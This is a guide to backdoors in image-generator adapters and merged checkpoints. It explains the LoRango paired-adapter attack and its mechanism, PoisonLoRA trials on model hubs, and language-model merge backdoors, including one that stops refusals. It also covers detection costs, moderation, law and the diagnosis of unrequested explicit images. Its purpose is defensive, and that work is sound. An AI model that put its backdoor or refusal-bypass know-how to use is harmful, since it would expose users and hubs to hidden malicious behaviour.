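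5. **Record the exact operation.** "Equal ratio" isn't enough. The record should give the formula, every share, the model subtracted in any "add difference" step, any separate block ratios and the scale of every baked adapter. SuperMerger, a merging add-on, saves a history of its merges, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms. ComfyUI stores the full workflow inside the checkpoints it saves.

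6. **Test the finished file as if a stranger had made it.** Include every ingredient's activation word, alone and in combination. Clean results for the ingredients aren't enough, because some backdoors need two files to work, and in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) a language-model backdoor went from 0% in its own file to over 91% after merging.

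7. **Publish the record with the merge.** If an ingredient later proves to have a backdoor, anyone with the record, the original file and the base model can subtract its share:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha_{\text{bad}}(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0)$$

This works for merges made by averaging or addition, apart from small rounding errors. Rebuilding the merge without the bad file is safer if all the other files are still available. In either case, it is safer to test the result again.

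## Loading adapters together: harmless alone, harmful as a pair

*LoRango* introduced an attack in September 2026 in which the trigger is a second adapter instead of a phrase in the prompt. Each adapter does its advertised job, such as adding a style, when loaded alone. When someone loads both, the generator draws the attacker's target, even from an ordinary prompt. Both are standard adapter files that need no special software.

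Researchers had already split backdoors across files for other kinds of models. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image-recognition and language models that each seemed harmless until somebody merged them. The backdoor succeeded about as often as random guessing before the merge, and could succeed nearly 100% of the time afterwards. *LoRango* also cites Colluding LoRA, an attack on language models in which adapters that look harmless separately stop the model from refusing requests when loaded together.

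### How two files share one backdoor

The researchers call the two files the Signature and the Payload. Their hidden parts interact in the denoiser's feed-forward layers, which in Stable Diffusion use a design called GEGLU. These layers compute two sets of numbers, values and gates, then apply a function called GELU to each gate and multiply the result by the matching value. GELU turns strongly negative gates into almost zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged.

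The Signature adds a faint pattern, the code, to the numbers inside the layer. The Payload adds two opposing responses, a signal branch and a reference branch, which cancel unless the code shifts the signal branch's gate. Their combined effect is roughly

$$R = u\,[\phi(b+\delta) - \phi(b)]$$

Here $u$ is the strength of the Payload's response, $\phi$ is GELU, $b$ is the gate's usual level and $\delta$ is the shift that the code causes. Suppose $u$ is 10, $b$ is 1 and the matching code shifts the gate by 1. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which gives these results:

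| Files loaded | Signal branch | Reference branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payload alone | 8.4 | −8.4 | 0 |
| Matched pair | 19.5 | −8.4 | 11.1 |
| Payload with another pair's Signature | 8.6 | −8.4 | 0.2 |

The last row uses an assumed gate shift of only 0.02 for the wrong code. Each pair has its own code, and the researchers chose codes that overlap very little, so a Payload barely responds to another pair's Signature.

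GEGLU makes this possible because it multiplies the Payload's values by gates that the Signature has shifted, so the pair can have a large effect that neither file has alone. In a purely linear layer, if the Signature alone changed the output by $s$ and the Payload alone by $p$, both together would change it by exactly $s + p$. Files that look harmless alone need $s$ and $p$ to be close to zero, so their sum would be too.

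That argument covers only one layer. The weights of two consecutive linear layers multiply, and the product $(W_2 + P)(W_1 + S)$ contains the term $PS$, which exists only when both files are loaded. Benign adapters also affect each other this way when people stack them, so an unexpected interaction is not proof of a backdoor.

The hidden parts add little to the file size. On SDXL, each file grew from 5.8 million weights to 6.4 million, or from 11.6 to 12.8 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The hidden parts occupy four to eight feed-forward layers, depending on the target. PEFTGuard, the weight-reading detector that Chen and colleagues tested, examined only attention matrices, so it would not have checked those layers. An inspector could list the layers that each adapter changes and more closely examine any that changes only a few of the feed-forward layers, but an attacker could easily hide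 that pattern by training the advertised style in the other feed-forward layers.

### How often the pair worked

The main test used 3,000 images for each entry in this table, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging whether the target appeared:

| Files loaded | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Payload alone | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Matched pair | 98.7% | 97.9% |

Clean versions of the same adapters never produced the target when loaded alone, so the 2.8% to 4.6% rate gives testers a way to detect the attack. A tester who made 300 images with one of the backdoored adapters would expect 8 to 14 of them to show the target, and 64 to 106 images would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would still have to recognise the target as wrong, which is easy for a bloody scene but hard for a slightly different material.

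The researchers also compared images from each altered file with images from its clean version, using the same prompts and starting noise. The average squared difference per pixel was only 0.002 to 0.006. Even with an average that low, a few pairs could differ greatly, so a tester should look at the individual images.

Another test used four pairs on SDXL, with 100 images each. The pairs changed the main object, the overall style, the material or the structure of the scene, and succeeded in 98% to 100% of images. The researchers then tried all 12 mismatched combinations. The target appeared in six of 1,200 images (0.5%), five of which involved the same Payload. With eight pairs, none of the 5,600 images from mismatched combinations showed a target, but the files, loaded alone, also changed ordinary images more.

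The 0.5% for mismatched pairs and the 2.8% to 4.6% for single files are not directly comparable, because the two tests probably counted activations differently or used different files. It would be strange for a mismatched pair to activate less often than one of its files does alone.

A test of how many layers the attack needs raises a further doubt about how successes were counted. The success rate was 99% with eight layers and 46% with one. But with one layer, the images were hardly any closer to the target, as measured by CLIP, than images from the clean pair. Either the judge counted weak matches as successes, or some of the clean pair's images would also have counted. This matters less for the main result, where images moved clearly towards the target.

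Loading other adapters as well did not reliably stop the attack. The table shows success rates, again from 100 images each:

| Unrelated adapters also loaded | Object | Style | Material | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 99% | 87% | 95% | 95% |

The pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a checkpoint compatible with SDXL adapters. Success rates were 95% to 100%, although three of the four effects were weaker. On newer designs, the success rates were 95% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% for FLUX.1-schnell, but each was measured on only 20 images, so the true rate on FLUX could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

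For explicit and disturbing content, the researchers combined the four types of change with the same six categories that Lyu and colleagues used for MasqLoRA, from nudity to self-harm. They made 1,000 images for each of the 24 combinations, and 17 combinations reached their 80% threshold. Some of the other seven scored between 79% and 80%, so the threshold makes little practical difference. The results do not include rates for clean pairs or for either file alone, so it is unclear how much of the content the backdoor caused and how well the pair would hide an explicit target.

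### Would anyone load both files?

The researchers did not try the attack on a live hub. The victim has to load both files, and two adapters chosen at random from a thousand have a 1 in 499,500 chance of being a particular pair. An attacker would have to give people a reason to use the two together, for example by publishing a character and a matching costume as a set.

How often people load two adapters at once varies widely between services. *SwiftDiffusion* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 requests to two image services for online retail. Two adapters were used in 91% of requests to one service and 19% of requests to the other. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied a separate set of 68,195 records from Alibaba's commercial image generation in late 2024. Only 1.6% of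 those records involved several adapters.

Civitai's users are probably closer to the people an attacker would want to reach. According to Civitai's *New Pricing Model for Additional Resource Usage*, the site's most popular images rarely use more than two adapters, although its price list covers up to 12 added files. LoRango needs only two adapters, so keeping to small stacks doesn't protect users.

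The attack's strength also depends on the scales at which the files are loaded. In the numerical example, loading both at 0.5 halves the code's shift and the Payload's strength, which reduces the total from 11.1 to about 2.8. The attack still succeeded in at least 81% of images at every scale, resolution, guidance strength and number of denoising steps the researchers tried. But they don't report a test in which a user picks two files from a hub and adjusts their scales by eye.

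A LoRango pair also puts its target in nearly every image when it works, so a hobbyist would notice immediately and could stop using the files. The greater risk is to services that show images to customers without anyone checking them first. If a service approves adapters one at a time, a user who knows about a pair could also load two approved files to make images that the service's rules forbid.

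### Counting the combinations

Single-file tests, such as the search for text triggers that Liu and Zhang designed, don't look for a companion file. The direct alternative is to load every pair and make some images. The number of pairs among $n$ adapters is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

At two seconds an image, with one image per pair, a single graphics card would need these times:

| Adapters | Pairs | Time |
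|---|---|---|
| 50, in one person's collection | 1,225 | 41 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 11.6 days |
| 63,288, collected from one large hub | 2.0 billion | 127 years |
| 868,069, trained on Civitai in one month | 377 billion | About 24,000 years |

The figure of 63,288 comes from *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on finding adapters made for child sexual abuse images. The last row uses RunPod's figure for adapters trained, not published, so it is a better guide to how quickly the number of pairs grows than to how many pairs any hub would have to check.

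One image per pair is a reasonable start because loading both files is the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess a word. A pair that works 98.7% of the time will almost certainly show its target in the first image, but less reliable pairs would need a second.

Loading the files can take longer than making the images. In the Alibaba records, loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average. If a tester keeps one adapter loaded and replaces only the other, each pair takes about 6.4 seconds, and testing every pair among a thousand adapters takes 37 days. Keeping all the files in memory would avoid most of the loading time.

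Pairs that can't be loaded together don't need testing. If a thousand adapters were split evenly among five incompatible families of base models, the number of pairs to test would fall from 499,500 to 99,500. Testing triples would take far longer, because a thousand adapters make about 166 million of them, and generating one image for each would take more than ten years.

### Choosing which combinations to test

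Most users need to test only the adapters they plan to load together. Three adapters form three pairs and one triple, so generating ten images for each combination takes 80 seconds at two seconds per image. The test can use ordinary prompts, but the adapter scales should include 1.0.

A service can start by testing the combinations its users request. Among the 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times in the Alibaba data, Zhang and colleagues found only 68 pairs that recurred often enough to count as regular partners. Making 300 images with each of those pairs would take 11 hours.

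Past requests also predict many of the pairs in other requests. When the researchers listed each adapter's three most frequent partners from 80% of the multi-adapter requests, the lists covered 79.5% of the pairs in the remaining requests. Lists of ten partners covered 94.3%. With 874 adapters, three partners each make at most 2,622 pairs, so generating ten images per pair would take under 15 hours. But the records had no dates, so the researchers divided the requests at random. The lists would probably cover fewer of the pairs in next month's requests, and they can't include a newly published malicious pair until someone has used it.

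Publishers' recommendations help fill that gap. If a publisher has 20 compatible adapters, they form 190 pairs, and generating ten images with each pair takes just over an hour. The tester should also include any files that the download page recommends or that its sample images used, even if they come from other accounts, because one attacker can publish under two names.

Testers might also be able to check many pairs at once, because LoRango's attack still worked in 87% to 99% of images when four unrelated adapters were loaded with its pair, making six in all. Six adapters contain 15 pairs, so testing every pair among a thousand adapters could take as few as 33,334 images instead of 499,500, or 18.5 hours instead of 11.6 days. If an image looked suspicious, the tester would check its 15 pairs separately. Six clashing styles would make some images hard to judge, and nobody has yet measured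 how many backdoors this method would miss.

A tester might also avoid making finished images. To isolate the effect of a pair, the *LoRango* researchers compare the numbers $h$ inside the denoiser under four conditions:

$$I = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{Signature}} - h_{\text{Payload}} + h_{\text{neither}}$$

If the effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. The tester can reuse the single-file and clean measurements, so each new pair needs only one more run. Measuring one denoising step instead of all 30 would cut the time for a thousand adapters to roughly nine hours, not counting loading. The researchers used $I$ to build the attack and did not test it as a detector. Honest adapters interact too, so a tester would first have to measure many clean pairs to learn what value of $I$ is unusual.

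## Checking uploads at a model hub

A hub's operator can check a file before anyone downloads it and compare it with every other upload. If the hub runs its own online generator, the operator can also look at the pictures people make with the file. But hubs receive too many files for their staff to study each one, so they rely heavily on publishers' descriptions and users' complaints.

### What Civitai and Hugging Face check now

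Civitai runs two sites, civitai.com and civitai.red, and restricts mature content on the first. Since early November, publishers have been able to give a model a separate title, description and cover on each site, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the hub's weekly change log. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as the publisher types and again when they save it. Both pages offer the same file, so a model with a tame page on civitai.com may still be able to generate explicit images.

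Since October, Civitai has also refused to publish a file that is already live on another creator's model, and it unpublishes any copies it finds when scanning files. This protects creators from simple theft, but an altered copy has a different hash, so it won't match the original. Publishers can appeal through an online form if Civitai removes their model.

Pictures made with Civitai's online generator get a rating, and the generator on civitai.com blocks mature results. Civitai used to check the captions of pictures that people supplied for training adapters on its site, but since October it has checked only the activation word, which it calls the trigger word. The change log doesn't include the criteria for the caption check. A check of the text alone would probably have accepted the caption "cool car", even if the picture showed a cat.

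In May 2025, Civitai announced that "real-person likeness content is no longer permitted" and said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return. Earlier that spring, it had banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In October 2026, Civitai added violence against minors to the list of prohibited content on both of its sites. On civitai.com, it also replaced a vague line about inappropriate situations with specific bans, including one on sexual content involving minors in any style.

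Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content involving minors, nonconsensual sexual content and the release of other people's private information, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Publishers must also take steps before uploading to reduce the risk of certain misuse, including the creation of child sexual exploitation material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A dishonest publisher can ignore this duty. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and publishers who disagree can complain by email.

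Hugging Face scans for malware automatically, but it seems to enforce its content rules mostly after complaints. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) concluded this in *Deepfakes on Demand* after finding almost 200 models of real people on the site in December 2024, none of which mentioned consent. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that models are hard to moderate because they can produce increasingly varied content, and that the company weighs each case in context.

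### Open and hidden capabilities

A rule against every model that can draw explicit pictures would exclude Stable Diffusion 1.5 and much of what people have built on it, so hubs tend to judge models by their purpose. GitHub, which hosts software, describes this approach in *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. It bans projects designed for or promoting nonconsensual explicit images, and its reviewers consider how a project is configured and marketed. Under a rule like this, the same weights are acceptable as a general model that can draw nudity but not on a page advertising fake nudes of real people.

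Civitai's earlier policy had a large gap because the site judged models by their pages. Hawkins and colleagues found that a publisher could upload a model of a real person without breaking the letter of the rules, provided that the sample images weren't sexual. Some publishers stated in the description that the training pictures were explicit. The May 2025 ban closed that gap for real people. The rules still allow models of invented adults that can generate explicit images.

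Moderators can sometimes work out a model's purpose from the files stored alongside it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress. The model's file name didn't mention pornography, but many other models in the same directory were clearly for pornography.

Suppose two adapters imitate watercolours, but one has a backdoor that makes it draw nudity when the prompt contains a secret string. Both publishers can show genuine watercolour samples, use accurate tags and answer questions politely, so a moderator cannot tell the adapters apart by reading their pages.

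Even a moderator who saw a suspicious picture might struggle to prove that it was deliberate. Clean models sometimes draw a brand logo or an explicit image that nobody requested, and Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss a planted logo as a random fault, which would delay its removal. A hub could avoid arguing about intent by requiring publishers to disclose any special behaviour that a phrase or companion file activates. Moderators would then only need to show that the behaviour exists and that the page doesn't mention it.

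### PoisonLoRA on Civitai and LibLib

Chen and colleagues altered adapters with their PoisonLoRA attacks and uploaded them to Civitai and LibLib. Both hubs accepted the files, and the researchers then ran them on the hubs' own generators. On Civitai, they tested five adapters for each target. A scam web address appeared in 85% to 100% of images generated with the trigger, and the Nike logo appeared in 96% to 100%.

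The trial covered only those two targets, so it provides no evidence about whether a hub would stop the secret-string attack. A sexual image from that attack might pass the upload checks and then fail Civitai's rating of generated pictures.

The uploads were also private, and the researchers deleted them immediately afterwards, so nobody else could download, review or report the files. Chen and colleagues say they don't claim that the attack would survive later rescans, retrospective moderation or user reports. They write in their abstract that the platforms didn't detect the adapters, but the evidence covers only the checks at upload and a short period of private use.

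The researchers sent both hubs a summary of the attacks with working examples and contacted them twice. Both acknowledged the findings, but neither gave a detailed plan for a fix.

### Counts of openly harmful models

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's public interface to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Of these models, 80% were also tagged "LoRA". Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

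The researchers also examined 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families on both hubs, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each name and description to decide whether the model was for making pictures of a real person:

| Model family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

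About 96% of these models depicted women. The two columns aren't fully comparable because the Civitai figures cover only adapters, while the Hugging Face figures include other kinds of model.

A few accounts uploaded many of the "Celebrity" models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one, a single account had uploaded 975 and about half had uploaded only one. Banning the most active publishers would therefore remove many files quickly but leave those from the many accounts that uploaded only one or a few.

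404 Media, citing research by Wagner and Cetinic, reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after its May 2025 ban. This is consistent with the Oxford count. Publishers were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month by December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

The ban removed a convenient source of the files, but copies remained elsewhere. Hugging Face had at least 5,000, often under generic names that made them harder to find. That is about a tenth of the number of known deletions, not counting private copies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hub, Tensor.Art, also announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models.

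The most recent study, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), concerns Spaces, apps that run on Hugging Face's site so that users don't have to download a model. Researchers examined the most widely used Spaces and created some of their own. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of checking the output. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), seven of the nine image-editing tools tested produced fake nudes without any need to get round a safeguard.

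AI Forensics says it criticizes only intimate images of real people made without their consent, not pornography in general. Its findings concern tools that did what users asked, so they are evidence of weak moderation, not backdoors.

Some evidence suggests that hubs enforce their strictest rules better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai advertised for photorealistic pictures of minors. They also cite Civitai's statement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. Civitai reported its progress to Thorn, a child-protection organisation that collects such information by survey, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*.

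For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models they counted. They classified the models by their names, tags and descriptions, much as a moderator would. Like the hub, they would have missed any model whose publisher had hidden its purpose.

### Backdoors outside research

Researchers made the backdoored adapters in the PoisonLoRA, MasqLoRA and LoRango studies themselves. These studies show that working backdoors are possible, and Chen and colleagues' trial shows that two kinds can pass a hub's upload checks. None of this work shows that an attacker has published a backdoored adapter or estimates how many are on hubs. However, Ali found malicious code, a separate threat, in an adapter on Hugging Face that ran commands when opened.

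A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that hubs are free of backdoors, since users may never notice one.

A survey could better estimate how common backdoors are. If researchers checked 300 randomly chosen adapters from a hub with a test that never missed a backdoor, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the hub's adapters had one. Civitai counted 320,300 published resources in 2024, and 1% of that is about 3,200 files. If the test found only half of all backdoors, the limit would double to about 2%, or 6,400 files. The survey would set no useful limit on backdoors triggered by secret strings, because image tests almost never find them.

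### Making test images at upload

In its child-safety commitments, Civitai promises to assess its own models before hosting them, for instance by having testers try to make them produce harmful output. For third-party models, it promises to set clear rules and try to minimise its hosting of models that can generate child sexual abuse material. Chen and colleagues recommend that hubs test the behaviour of uploaded models in an isolated environment.

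Making 100 images with each of the 868,069 adapters that users reportedly trained on Civitai in one month, at two seconds per image, would take

$$\frac{868{,}069 \times 100 \times 2}{3{,}600} \approx 48{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That would keep 67 graphics processors busy all month. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, it would cost about $48,000.

A hub needs to test only the files that people publish. In 2024, people published about 26,700 resources a month on Civitai. Testing that many would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or two GPUs running all month. The number of uploads has probably grown since then, but a large hub could afford to test even ten times as many.

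The larger problem is that 100 images may not reveal a target that rarely appears without the trigger. If an adapter shows its target in 4% of images without the trigger, as one of the logo adapters did on Civitai, the test has a 98% chance of producing at least one stray logo. But it would probably miss the web address, which never appeared by accident in that trial.

A hub knows what people type into its generator, which helps it choose test prompts. An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off a backdoor has to choose a word they use often, so the hub can test the most common words from real prompts in combination with each adapter's activation word. These tests would not find a backdoor triggered by a long secret string. Testing 10,000 words on every published file would take about 148,000 GPU-hours a month, but testing them on only the most popular 1% of files would take about 1,500.

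Moderators would also have to review false alarms. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one image in 1,000, about 9.5% of clean adapters will have at least one flagged image among their 100. With 26,700 uploads a month, that is about 2,500 clean files to review. Requiring two flagged images would reduce that to about 120 if the judge's mistakes were independent, but it would also miss some backdoors that rarely activate by accident. The judge should compare each image with the file's description, since an explicit picture is expected from an openly explicit model.

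### Watching the hub's own generator

A hub that runs an online generator can also examine the images its users make. This could reveal a secret-string backdoor without the hub having to guess the string, because the people who know it would type it.

Suppose users make 10,000 pictures with a watercolour adapter from prompts that contain no sexual words. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, the hub should expect about ten flagged images. If it flags 60 instead, and 50 of their prompts contain the same meaningless string, a moderator has probably found both the backdoor and its trigger.

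Checking the images would take little extra computing on a hub that already rates them, and blocking explicit results would protect the hub from most of the harm. But analysing prompts raises privacy concerns, and the method would not detect an attacker who uses the file only at home. It also works only if enough people use the trigger on the hub.

### Scanning weights and comparing files

Scanning a file's weights takes much less computation than generating images from it, but the detector PEFTGuard wrongly flagged about a third of clean adapters. A hub therefore shouldn't remove files because of a weight scan alone.

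Comparing parts of files looks more promising for detecting one known attack. PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack leaves some of an adapter's matrices unchanged, so hashing each matrix separately could still reveal matches with the original. A new upload would deserve a careful look if hundreds of its matrices were identical to those in another creator's adapter and a few differed.

Storing a 32-byte hash of every matrix in 868,069 adapters would take only about 14 gigabytes if each adapter had 500 matrices. A match is only a reason to ask questions, because an honest publisher might have modified somebody's adapter with permission. Saving the numbers at a different precision would change all the hashes, so the hub should also look for matrices that are nearly the same. Neither method would catch concept hijacking.

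Nobody has reported testing this kind of matching against PoisonLoRA. A hub could start by running it on its existing files to see how often benign adapters share matrices.

### Tracking lineage and testing again

Chen and colleagues also recommend tracking which files went into each merge. If someone found a backdoor in a file, the hub could then notify people who had downloaded the file and look for every merge that contained it. Tracking wouldn't detect a new backdoor.

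Such a search can miss many files when records are incomplete. Suppose a bad adapter went into 20 merges, and each of those went into five more, making 120 affected files. If publishers declared only half of their ingredients, the hub would find about ten of the first 20 merges and 25 of the other 100. It would miss the remaining 85 unless it also compared their weights. Requiring publishers to list each ingredient's hash would help, and a hub can fill in the record automatically for merges and adapters made with its own tools.

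Hubs should also retest old files, because a judge or detector may improve after a file has passed. If the hub keeps the original test images, it can run a new judge on them without generating more. At 100 kilobytes per image, storing the test images for each month's 26,700 uploads would take about 267 gigabytes. The hub would need the file itself to test new prompts or run a new weight scan.

It makes sense to repeat the tests when a file becomes popular. Since a few files account for nearly all downloads, retesting those would protect most users with a small share of the work needed to retest every file. A hub should also retest when a publisher replaces a file or when several users report the same unexpected image.

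### Legal duties in the US, EU and UK

In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires websites that host users' content to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, whether AI-generated or a photograph, within 48 hours of a valid request. Fanvue, a subscription site for creators, describes in its *New Policy* (2026) how it interprets its duties under this Act and a newer British one. It says it will also take reasonable steps to remove very similar copies and prevent people from uploading the image again.

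For a model hub, this clearly covers sample pictures and user galleries. It is much less clear that it covers a model file, which can produce such an image but isn't one. A woman could therefore have the right to get the sample pictures removed while the adapter trained on her face stayed online, unless the hub's own rules prohibited the adapter. Federal law also requires a hub to report apparent child sexual abuse images that it knows about, but doesn't require it to search for them.

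In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to have a procedure for reporting and removing illegal content, which can include a model file if EU or national law prohibits distributing it. The Act doesn't impose a general duty to monitor uploads. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to make their output identifiable as synthetic. That duty doesn't apply to a hub just because it stores someone else's adapter, but it could apply if the hub offers its own generator.

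In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires sites with user-generated content to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it when they become aware of it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 amends that law, and Fanvue's *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* treats the amended law as imposing a notice-and-takedown duty for intimate images. The bill for the 2026 Act also contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Such an offence applies to the model itself, even if its page contains no illegal images. Civitai blocked UK visitors in July 2025 in response to the Online Safety Act.

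These laws cover particular kinds of images and tools, not concealment. A hub that learns of a backdoor producing illegal images may have to act, but whether it removes one that produces an unwanted logo will depend mainly on its own rules.

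## Finding the cause of an unrequested explicit image

An unrequested explicit image is much more likely to come from an ordinary checkpoint or adapter than from a backdoored one. Many popular files readily produce nudity, and the published backdoored adapters were made by researchers. A user or moderator can often find the cause by regenerating the image several times, changing one thing each time.

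### Images that appear to show a minor

Nobody should run these tests on a sexual image that appears to show a child or a person whose age is unclear. In the US and the UK, making or possessing such an image can be a serious crime even if a computer generated it, and each test could produce another one. Users and moderators shouldn't assume that any legal exception for testing covers them.

The right response is to stop generating and not copy the image or send it to anyone, including the hub. People in the US can report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and people in the UK to the Internet Watch Foundation. Elsewhere, the police can say where to report it. A report can identify the files and describe in words what happened. It is best to get legal advice before deleting anything. A US hub must preserve what it reports for a year, so its moderators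 can't simply erase it.

Reading an adapter's metadata before testing it lowers the risk, because reading metadata creates no images. Wagner and Cetinic found tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors in about 5.6% of popular Civitai files with readable training captions. A user who finds such tags should report the adapter without testing it.

### Innocent causes and their rates

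The checkpoint is a good place to start, since its maker may have trained it on adult images or merged it from checkpoints trained on them. Wagner and Cetinic gave Civitai's ten most downloaded checkpoints the prompts "woman" and "man". The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of these checkpoints derive, had a milder bias. All the images started from the same random noise, so the test doesn't measure how often the checkpoints produce nudity.

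The base model matters too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that searches for adult content using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned over 179,000 hits for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose developer had filtered adult images from the training data.

Few studies measure nudity from neutral prompts, and most of those are old. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) used dictionary nouns as prompts, and the generator's safety filter blanked 1.76% of about 262,000 images. That figure includes false alarms, such as images for "system clock", and images for a few nouns that were themselves sexual. Chen and colleagues found no sexual images when they used everyday photo captions with a clean line-art adapter on the DreamShaper checkpoint.

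Prompts that mention people carry more risk of an unrequested explicit image. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with requests for front-facing photographs. A detector's average score for sexual content, which is different from the share of images that were sexual, was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Filtering the training data hadn't removed the problem. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) used non-sexual descriptions of people with two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. Both produced some nudity, although F-Lite's developers had trained it on safe-for-work images.

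An ambiguous word in the prompt, such as "body", can have a large effect on how often images are explicit. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's adjective followed by "body", as in "Japanese body". Averaged over 50 countries, 35% of the images were explicit, and for Japan the rate was over 75%. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports partial nudity in a few images of a "sarong", and more when the prompt included a dictionary definition containing the word "body".

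An artist's name can also cause an unrequested explicit image. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still produced sexual content for some prompts even when users added "with clothes". SDXL produced safe images for all 29 prompts whose sexual associations were only implicit. Most of those prompts concerned art.

Adapters often have sexual material in their training sets. Among the popular Civitai files whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about half had at least one sex-related tag. Automatic captioning programs wrote many of these tags, so an adapter's maker may not have read them closely.

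Training on harmless images can bring back nudity that earlier training had suppressed. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to avoid nudity, then trained it on Pokémon pictures. When they used adapters for both stages, the share of nude images rose from 0.74% to 5.78%. The Pokémon training undid the safety training before the model learned the cartoon style. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a similar partial reversal on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, but with only a few dozen images.

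Finally, the user may have set an adapter's scale so high that the image follows the adapter's training pictures instead of the prompt, including any words about clothing. None of these studies gives the rate of unrequested explicit images for a current community checkpoint with a typical user's prompts, so the user has to measure the normal rate on their own files.

### The order of the tests

1. Save the original image, the full prompt and negative prompt (the words describing what to avoid), and the seed, which is the number that determines the starting noise. Also record the sampler, number of steps, guidance strength, image size, and every file's full hash and scale. Many programs write most of these settings into the image file, but a screenshot loses them. The list should include embeddings, which are easy to forget. The most downloaded add-on in Wagner and Cetinic's ranking was EasyNegative,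 an embedding for the negative prompt. The number of steps matters because Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found that using fewer steps raised the rate of unsafe images, though they tested explicit prompts.

2. Make the image again with the same settings. An identical result suggests that the record is complete. A different one suggests that a file or program has changed, or that the program adds words to the prompt automatically. Then make 100 images with new seeds to estimate the rate. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will be explicit, so finding none may only mean that the original image was a rare accident.

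3. Remove one file at a time, restoring each before removing the next. If the rate collapses only when a particular adapter is missing, that adapter is at least part of the cause. If explicit images continue with no adapters or embeddings loaded, replace the checkpoint with its base model. If they stop, the checkpoint is responsible, and if they continue, the prompt probably is. If no single removal makes much difference, two files may each be able to cause the problem.

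4. Starting from the checkpoint alone, restore each adapter by itself and then in pairs. If two adapters produce explicit images only together, they may be a backdoored pair, but two honest styles that both favour bare skin could have the same effect.

5. Drop words from the prompt one by one. When the rate falls, try the missing word in an unrelated prompt, with and without the suspect file. If the word produces nudity on the base model, it is ambiguous. If it does so only with the adapter, the adapter has given it a special association. A phrase such as "cool car" may stop working when either word is missing, so two neighbouring words can both look responsible.

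6. Vary the suspect adapter's scale while keeping everything else the same. The rate should change if the adapter is responsible.

### What a scale curve shows

Chen and colleagues ran this last test on their PoisonLoRA backdoors. These are the success rates with the trigger present for the four altered versions of a line-art adapter:

| Scale | Web address | Nike logo | Sexual images | Bloody images |
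|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 54% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 62% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 80% | 48% | 56% |
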